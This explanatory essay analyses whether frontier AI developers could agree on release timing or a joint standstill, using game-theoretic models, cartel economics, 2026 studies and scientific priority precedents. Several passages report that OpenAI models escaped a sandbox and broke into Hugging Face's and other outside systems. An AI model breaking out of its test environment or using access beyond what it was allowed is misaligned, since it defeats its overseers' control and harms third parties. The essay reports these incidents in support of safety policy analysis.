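# Could frontier AI developers agree on release timing or a mutual standstill?

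## What the developers would be agreeing to

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's SpaceX since February. These companies compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power, and their leaders say this competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone. They could ease the problem by agreeing on when to release their models, or by agreeing to stop or slow development together. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI was still proposing such arrangements to its rivals, and Anthropic to the US Congress.

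Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling them. By the summer of 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the work of building its successors. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By mid-September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that development needs to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

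### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a model. They use many specialised chips to process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) until it predicts the data well. This takes weeks or months and uses much of a company's best hardware. In post-training, the company trains the model further on worked examples, graded answers and practical tasks such as coding, so that it can follow instructions and carry out long jobs.

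Testing overlaps with all of this. Staff, outside evaluators and sometimes government agencies measure what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and how it behaves when it has the opportunity to misbehave. The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model for their work, including AI research. Release comes last. Most frontier developers sell access to the model and keep the weights private. A developer can also publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run and nobody can recall.

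An agreement could apply at any of these points. The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 illustrate the range, although Anthropic took them alone. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the software that spots attempts at misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. A company could adopt any one of these measures without the rest.

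A late release usually doesn't mean that development has slowed, though outsiders may mistake it for a slowdown because release is the stage they see. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports two decisions that OpenAI made within about a week in September 2026. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, which delayed future models. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". By itself, holding back Astra delayed only customers' access to it.

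The difference between agreeing on release timing and agreeing to a standstill grows as models do more of the research. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, reports that AI models write 80% of Anthropic's code and that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, and the rate at which models improve is a better one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

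Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January, gives it to its researchers the same day and holds back its release until 1 April. If the model doubles their speed, by April they will have made six months of progress at their unaided rate. The delay would keep the model from the public for three months without slowing work on its successor. A 14-day ban on using the model for research would reduce the six months of progress to about five and a half. The ban's actual effect would be even smaller, since the researchers would still have the previous model to help them.

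A late release costs the company revenue, which pays for the next training run. But serving customers also takes chips, so a developer that holds back a popular model may have more computing power for research. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for an Astra model in September was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

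An agreement on release dates also would not have covered all the conduct that alarmed the industry in July. OpenAI said that one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype it never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Five forms of restraint

Coordinated release is an agreement among developers about when, in what order, or after which tests they will make their models or findings available. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could agree that neither will sell a new model until the same outside body has tested its hacking ability. Both could keep training models under such an agreement.

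A standstill is a mutual agreement to stop a defined activity, for a period or until some condition holds. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has proposed both versions. Its 2023 open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A second letter, which had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and strong public support for developing it, so it might never end.

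Pacing slows the improvement of capabilities without stopping the work. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training". If every developer waited 60 days before using a new model to help build the next, they would all still be training models, but with a gap between generations.

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops regardless of what the others do. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported one in August, when OpenAI paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company tests it. OpenAI titled its own announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company called "pacing" what the reporter called a pause, so rivals who want to bind each other will need to be more precise about their wording.

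A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if named others verifiably do the same. Anthropic could, for example, promise to lengthen its wait from 14 days to 60 once OpenAI and Google DeepMind demonstrably waited 60 days too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revised safety policy makes a looser promise to match rivals' safety efforts, which is not the same as promising to stop when they stop. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training alone. Conditional commitments are still the most plausible route from separate pauses to a standstill, though they can also leave every developer waiting for the others. Once several developers have made promises that name one another, and each can see the others comply, the standstill exists without anyone having to go first.

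### Desirable, feasible, credible

People arguing about slowing AI tend to conflate three questions: whether restraint would be good, whether the parties could achieve it, and whether they would have any reason to believe each other's promises of restraint.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. The second and third reasons concern only whether a pause is desirable. The first also concerns feasibility, but only if we assume that those states would not stop. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but a rival has no obvious way to check what Anthropic believes.

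The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, distinguishes more clearly between whether AI progress can be slowed and whether it should be. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", but it does not ask anyone to slow down now and leaves open whether anyone should use those tools once they exist. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

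Sceptics mostly doubt that the developers' promises would be credible. When Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later Musk said that development should slow, but such a statement is easy to make and is weak evidence against Giansiracusa. A promise is credible when the other developers have reason to expect its maker to keep it, either because keeping it is in the maker's interest or because they would detect a breach and respond. Sincerity is not enough, because a sincere chief executive may have to answer to shareholders who do not share the commitment. It is also not necessary, since even a cynical company will keep its word if breaking it would do the company enough harm.

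Whether restraint is desirable depends on how dangerous the technology is and what people lose by waiting for it, and informed people disagree widely about both. The prospects of an agreement between developers depend on whether it is feasible and credible, which one can judge without settling that dispute.

### Six conditions for an agreement that holds

An agreement among frontier developers, whether on release or on a standstill, holds only if:

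1. each party gains more from mutual restraint than from racing or cheating;
2. its terms are definite;
3. the parties have reason to trust one another;
4. they can see breaches;
5. it is lawful;
6. outsiders cannot quickly undo it.

The familiar worry is that a developer could gain by defecting, which means breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain on those who keep it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its name from a problem in game theory. Each developer might prefer that all slow down, yet do better for itself by continuing, whatever the others do. A defector gains lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of another, measured in months of progress at the leader's normal rate. Constantin quotes Amodei as saying that the US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a few weeks of cheating could change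 their order.

Goodwill among developers is easier to find than definite terms for an agreement. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. A rival that signed it could not tell whether it had already exceeded the limit.

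Verification means checking that another party is doing what it agreed to do, and the more it covers, the less the parties have to trust each other. Amodei's main proposal for this is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with a desk, a badge and roughly an employee's access. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI will accept such evaluators too. For anything evaluators cannot see, developers would have to rely on each other's records, which are mixed. The 14 days that Anthropic adopted fall well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. A competitor might see that as an honest first step, or as a sign that commercial pressure weakens good intentions.

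Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, while Altman says that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The two positions are compatible, because a company can tighten its own safeguards without involving its rivals, and antitrust law may still restrict an agreement between them on when to sell a product.

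The outsiders are developers who never signed. They may be in another country, or they may be followers who catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they can close the gap while the signatories stand still, the agreement gains little time and puts the developers who keep it at a disadvantage.

A government can make an agreement lawful by statute or exemption. It can also define the terms precisely, place inspectors inside the companies, set fines high enough to make cheating unprofitable, and bind new domestic developers that never signed. It cannot order rivals to trust one another, but inspections and penalties would reduce how much trust they need. It has little power over foreign developers unless their own governments cooperate.

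In late September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined a voluntary White House accord. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, it includes internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The administration was considering whether to give it legal force. Audits would help the companies detect breaches of an agreement on release dates or training limits, but the companies would still have to make that agreement, because controls, audits and oversight do not in themselves set either.

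## Why each developer is tempted to break an agreement

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, agree not to train any model above a certain size for the next three months. Each then decides in private whether to hold back or to race. Game theorists represent this kind of choice with a table of payoffs, numbers that show how well each side does in each outcome. The units are arbitrary, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

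### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 6. Promises do not help, because A would want to race even if it were certain that B would keep its word. The developers need enforcement, and a penalty of more than 4 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other does, provided the penalty were certain to follow.

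A developer might rate the payoff from racing alone at 4 instead of 10 if it thought that racing ahead could cause a disaster that would ruin it and everyone else.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Here A does best by matching B, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. A nervous developer may prefer to race because its payoff from racing is never below 2. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, it expects 6p from holding back and 2 + 2p from racing, so it should hold back when p is at least one half. Enough assurance about B therefore gives A reason to hold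 back without a penalty for racing.

Some developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

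Amodei's preference fits both tables, since 6 is higher than 2 in each. Hassabis's answer is more informative because the question assumed that the others would hold back, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would still want to race even then. But such a developer would also have a reason to say yes, since it gains from its rivals' restraint whether or not it holds back itself. Neither statement is therefore enough to show which of the two games the developers are in.

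The economists Fudenberg and Koh argue that whether a developer is tempted to break an agreement depends on how dangerous the technology has become. In their analysis, two firms develop a technology, and further development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If one firm has stopped, the other does better to continue when another month of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the month's chance of disaster. If the month adds 3% to profits and carries a 1% risk, the firm continues. If the risk is 5%, it stops, provided its rival has also stopped. The same two firms could therefore start in a prisoner's dilemma and be in a stag hunt a few years later.

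That works only if both firms consider the danger high enough. If A puts the monthly risk at 5% and B puts it at 1%, A is in a stag hunt with an opponent that intends to cheat. The calculation also counts only the harm to the firm itself, which is a small part of the harm a catastrophe would do.

Accepting terms that would hurt a cheat more than an honest developer is better evidence of sincerity. Such terms include a large deposit that the developer forfeits if it trains above the limit, and outside evaluators who are free to report what they see. A developer with stag-hunt payoffs gives up little by agreeing to them, because it has no wish to race while the others hold back. Refusal would be weaker evidence of insincerity, since an honest company might fear a false accusation or the theft of its secrets.

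### When the same developers meet again

The tables describe a single decision, but developers would face the same choice every few months and could retaliate. T is the payoff from cheating, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, and P is the payoff from mutual racing. The discount factor d, which lies between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round.

Suppose both developers hold back until one of them cheats, after which both race for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Keeping the agreement brings R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

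d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the right-hand side is 4/8, so restraint holds if d is at least 0.5. If the breach goes unseen for k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them before the racing starts, and the condition becomes

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For a breach that lasts three rounds, d must be at least 0.79. A larger prize for cheating raises this minimum further, as the last column shows.

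| Rounds before the others respond (k) | Lowest d that sustains restraint, T = 10 | Lowest d, T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Ordinary impatience hardly matters here, since at an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting three months takes only a little over 2% off the value of a payoff. But d also includes the chance that there will be a next round worth playing. If there is a 30% chance in any quarter that some developer, perhaps one outside the agreement, gets decisively ahead and ends the contest, d falls to about 0.68. Restraint then holds if the response to a breach comes after one quarter, but not if it takes two.

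Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, would make this worse. A short lead could grow instead of fading, which raises T. A developer far enough ahead would also have little to fear from rivals who started racing again, so that threat would no longer deter it from breaking the agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that very rapid progress would make AI development "more like a one-shot game than an iterated game". An agreement therefore has better prospects before developers think the race is about to be decided, but the danger also looks smaller then, and fewer of them see a need for an agreement.

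### Cheating in secret

Economists first studied hidden breaches of agreements in cartels. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats policing as a cartel's central problem. A member that secretly cuts its price wins customers from the others. The others see only that customers are leaving, which also happens for ordinary reasons, so they have to infer cheating from the pattern of their losses. This is easier when there are few sellers. Stigler observed that cartels work best against buyers who fully and accurately report the prices they are offered, as governments do when they open sealed bids in public.

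*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) examines the problem of false alarms. The firms in the model see only the market price, which falls if one of them secretly overproduces but also if demand is weak. They can sustain collusion by treating any price below a set level as a breach, competing hard for a fixed period, and then returning to the agreement. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms have to go through with them, because cheating would pay if they excused low prices.

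A developer that sees a rival release a surprisingly strong model has the same difficulty. The rival may have broken a training limit, or its researchers may have found a better method that the agreement allowed. Permanent retaliation would do lasting harm to both sides if the suspicion were mistaken, and a shorter punishment is often enough to deter cheating. With T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and d = 0.9, two rounds of racing deter a breach that the other side sees at once. The cheater gains 4, then loses 4 in each of the next two rounds, and those losses are worth about 6.8 when discounted to the time of the breach.

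But the cartel comparison makes an agreement between AI developers look easier to sustain than it would be. Firms can return to the old price after a price war, but six months of racing leaves every developer with more capable models and the knowledge of how to build them. Even a brief punishment therefore permanently gives up some of the safety that the agreement was meant to provide.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) directly analyse secrecy among AI developers. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. No disaster can occur while the leading firm's capability stays at or below what safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress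 and falls with its rival's.

When the danger is low, both firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing. When the danger is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would do better to slow down even if its rival never did. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, as in the stag hunt. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

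The two economists then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result. At intermediate levels of danger, and with a ceiling on the risk, pacing survives only if the lag between development and deployment is short enough. During the lag, a firm that cheats can develop at full speed while its rival paces, and it keeps that lead even after the rival finds out and starts to race. At low danger, pacing fails however short the lag is, while at high danger it can survive a lag of any length.

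An agreement that covers only release dates could make cheating more tempting. If developers learn about one another's progress mainly from releases, delaying releases gives a cheat longer to get ahead unnoticed. Developers could offset that by telling each other, or an outside evaluator, what they have built but not released.

However, faster detection can sometimes make stopping harder. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, also considers firms that fear their rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is high, two firms that are not of this type almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop together or race forever, and better monitoring can at first do harm. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither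 stops. In one of the paper's numerical examples, faster detection makes the joint stop unsustainable, and detection must then become about four times faster again before one firm can safely stop first and expect the other to follow. A fixed date on which all firms must stop at once, without waiting to see what others do, would reduce that temptation, but someone would have to make the date binding.

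### A race that happens only once

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leaves out retaliation. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only one can win.

Each of n teams has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

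Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But the reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

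If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so that weaker teams gamble more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. Setting µ = 2 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

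| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a large field then probably contains a strong team that can win without cutting corners. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, since knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. Knowing every team's capability is usually the most dangerous condition, but it can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

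These results depend heavily on the set-up. One team takes the whole prize, so a careful team that finishes second gains nothing. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others' choices. Precautions always slow a team down. The results also depend on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large enough, teams that know nothing about one another take every precaution. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is often worth less than people assume, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that the AI race may have no end point. Developers who expect to compete for decades have less reason to gamble on any one model.

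More information about rivals can increase the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team learns how strong its rivals are and can use that only to decide how much risk to take. In a repeated agreement, information can help because cheating is tempting when the others cannot see it. A developer that learns whether its rivals have kept their word can respond to a breach. The parties would therefore do best to disclose compliance while revealing as little as possible about how close the race is. That is hard in practice, since a record of a rival's training runs is evidence of both.

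Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also identified five things that make cooperation more likely. Four of them are changes to payoffs in the first table: raising the 6 that each side gets from mutual restraint, raising the 0 that a developer gets when it alone holds back, lowering the 10 for racing alone, and lowering the 2 for mutual racing. The fifth is each side's confidence that the other will cooperate, which grows as the payoffs change in these ways but can spiral downwards once either side starts to doubt.

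Self-regulation has worked better in some industries than in others. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. This may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. If so, even a fairly successful case of industry cooperation relied partly on the threat of government sanctions.

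### Estimates and experiments from 2026

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up developers from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may use for research, chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

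Gan separates two reasons companies rush. They compete commercially, so each gains by arriving before the others, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. Removing the competition before the second problem closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share depends on the order of removal, and averaging over both orders lowers it to 65%. The average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

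The numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to devote half their computing power to research. This method therefore attributes to the contest anything the other factors don't explain. If developers go fast partly because their leaders think the danger is small, that effect would be wrongly counted as part of the contest. The method also fails if the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then leads companies to devote half their computing power to research.

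Gan finds that when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Rules about safety spending are also a poor substitute for rules about speed in Gan's results, since requiring every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety would cut the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the September White House accord, under which each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

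The number of competitors also matters in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them.

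*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as the theory predicts, using the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played one of two companies in a race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but a winner who had often played Unsafe might lose everything. The maximum risk of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

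When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. Players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to take risks, though that result was weaker and depended on how the researchers specified the analysis. The researchers had not planned either test in advance. They had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would choose Safe more often, but the results supported neither prediction.

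A grim trigger relies on this kind of retaliation, which also means that one breach, or an apparent one, can start a cycle of retaliation. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether people will hold back together. In each round, two Unsafe players earned 2 each and two Safe players earned 1 each, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both players do better under mutual restraint. One player's recklessness also didn't endanger the other. An experiment that added a shared disaster and let the players make agreements would be closer to the developers' position.

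In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same race, with two to five players. The seven systems behaved very differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but still lose track of the state of the game, and changing how the game was presented could change how they played. Simulations with AI players are therefore a poor guide to what executives would do.

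### What a lead is worth

By late September 2026, Anthropic had set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in the leaked prospectus for its public offering, where it also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect years of rapid growth, and developers win customers by releasing new models, as the rush for Astra showed.

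Many people outside the companies also have a financial reason to dislike a standstill. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

Suppose investors thought a lasting lead would add 5% to the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion. Breaking an agreement to get that lead would be worth $70 billion. If the other developers had an even chance of catching the breach, the penalty would have to exceed $140 billion to deter it, though a smaller one could be enough if rivals would also retaliate. Few private contracts carry penalties that large.

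Safety failures cost money as well. After its agents broke into outside companies in July, OpenAI paused its training. In September Altman said it would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Askell and colleagues expect profit-seeking companies to invest in safety mainly because customers may leave an unsafe supplier, victims can sue and governments can impose rules. These pressures give companies some reason to prevent ordinary failures, but they weaken as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought its products.

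The harm also comes late. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into outside systems. A company that expects a disaster to hurt it has a reason to hold back when its rivals do, but one that dismisses the warnings will still expect the payoff of 10 in the first table.

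## Shared credit in science and the timing of AI releases

Scientists also race one another, and over time they have found ways to lose less by coming second. These methods narrow the gap between winner and loser, and none requires anyone to inspect a rival's laboratory. In the prisoner's dilemma above, narrowing the gap would mean lowering the 10 for racing alone and raising the 0 for holding back alone.

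### The reward for being first

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists work largely for recognition. They publish their findings in exchange for credit, most of which goes to whoever published first. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide a claim to priority into disclosure, when a researcher releases a finding, and validation, when other scientists judge whether it is correct and important. Biologists have usually done both at once by publishing in a journal, but a paper can spend months with reviewers, and a rival may publish in the meantime.

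The penalty for losing a scientific race varies. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein compared winners and losers of races to determine protein structures. The losers' papers were 18% less likely to appear in a top journal and received about a fifth fewer citations, so the losers still got substantial credit. The penalty seems smaller in research on ultracold atoms. Orzel, in *Today in "AMO Physics Is Way More Pleasant Than Biology"*, recalls many pairs and triplets of papers that reported essentially the same result within a few months, all in leading journals.

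### Scoop protection

A journal that offers scoop protection promises not to reject a paper for lack of novelty because a rival published the same finding shortly before. PLOS Biology set out its terms in a 2018 editorial, *The importance of being second*. A team has six months to submit its paper after a rival's appears in a journal or on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. The editors may consider papers submitted later case by case, and every paper must still meet the journal's usual standards. The editorial argues that a finding is more believable when two groups reach it independently, and that this kind of replication is better than an expensive repeat study afterwards.

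The six-month deadline also helps to separate rivals from imitators. A laboratory that was nearly finished when the first paper came out can meet it, but one that started after reading that paper usually can't.

PLOS later extended the six months to its other journals, most of which, according to PLOS, had protected authors only starting on the day they submitted. According to The Publication Plan's *Preprints support from EMBO and Big Biology* (2016), EMBO Press, which publishes molecular biology journals, originally protected authors starting on the day they posted a preprint, provided they submitted the paper within four months. EMBO Press now promises to consider a paper regardless of other papers published after the authors posted or submitted it. Journals affiliated with Review Commons, a service that reviews papers before their authors choose a journal, also protect authors starting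 on the date of the preprint.

eLife, another biology journal, offered scoop protection to reduce the pressure on authors to publish first, as its 2017 editorial *Beyond scoops to best practices* explains. The promise means less there today. Since January 2023, eLife has published every preprint it sends to reviewers, along with their reviews, and no longer decides afterwards whether to accept it. A rival's paper might still put the editors off sending a manuscript to review, but it cannot sink one that they have sent.

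There is little evidence about how much researchers use these policies. PLOS's editors called their experience "exemplary" and the scooped studies thorough, but they were judging their own policy. In *Worried about scooping?* (2022), a researcher at the Sainsbury Laboratory, a British plant science institute, was surprised at how many biologists seemed not to know that the protection existed. Authors who don't know about it will rush as much as before.

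### From Darwin and Wallace to the human genome

Charles Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years without publishing it when, in June 1858, he received an essay by Alfred Russel Wallace that set out much the same theory. Two of Darwin's friends, the geologist Charles Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker, arranged a joint presentation at the Linnean Society of London on 1 July. The audience heard part of an essay that Darwin had written in 1844 and part of a letter he had sent to an American botanist in 1857, followed by Wallace's essay. Darwin's earlier documents showed that he had not taken the idea from Wallace.

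Nobody had asked Wallace, who was in the Malay Archipelago, to agree to the arrangement, though he later said he was happy with it. Sharing the credit did not slow Darwin down. He set aside the long book he had been writing and quickly wrote a shorter one, *On the Origin of Species*, published in November 1859.

The two teams that raced to sequence the human genome competed for credit and also disagreed about access to the data. A consortium of publicly funded laboratories put its data online daily for anyone to use. Celera Genomics, a company led by Craig Venter, planned to sell access to its own database. Talks about combining the projects broke down in March 2000, largely over how long Celera could restrict other companies' use of the combined data. Ari Patrinos, who ran the US Department of Energy's share of the public project, then hosted private meetings at his home between Venter and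 Francis Collins, the public project's leading figure. On 26 June, Venter and Collins stood beside President Clinton at the White House and announced that both teams had completed a first draft.

Both drafts still had many gaps, and neither team had published a paper describing its draft, so the rivals had in effect picked a date and declared a tie. They also meant to publish together, but the issue that had ended the merger talks got in the way. The journal *Science* agreed to let Celera keep its data on its own website, with restrictions, instead of depositing it in the public database, so the consortium took its paper to *Nature*. The papers came out on 15 and 16 February 2001.

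The announcement let both projects claim the first draft, but it left open who could use the data and whose method had worked better. In 2002 leaders of the public project argued that Celera had relied heavily on the consortium's free data to assemble its sequence, which Celera's scientists disputed. Celera was willing to share credit for the genome but not customers, and it struggled to sell subscriptions when a free version was available. It then turned to developing drugs. Celera is a closer precedent for an AI developer than the public project because it had investors and a product.

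### Why models are harder to share than discoveries

These arrangements depend on a prize that the rivals can share. Credit is easy to share, because a second discoverer takes only a little of it from the first. Customers can be shared up to a point, and a developer that releases a month late can win many of them back with a better model. Capital is harder to win back if a company is about to sell shares to the public and its rival has just taken the lead. The head start on the next model is the hardest to share. It comes from using the new model for research, so the leader could share it only by letting its rival use the model too.

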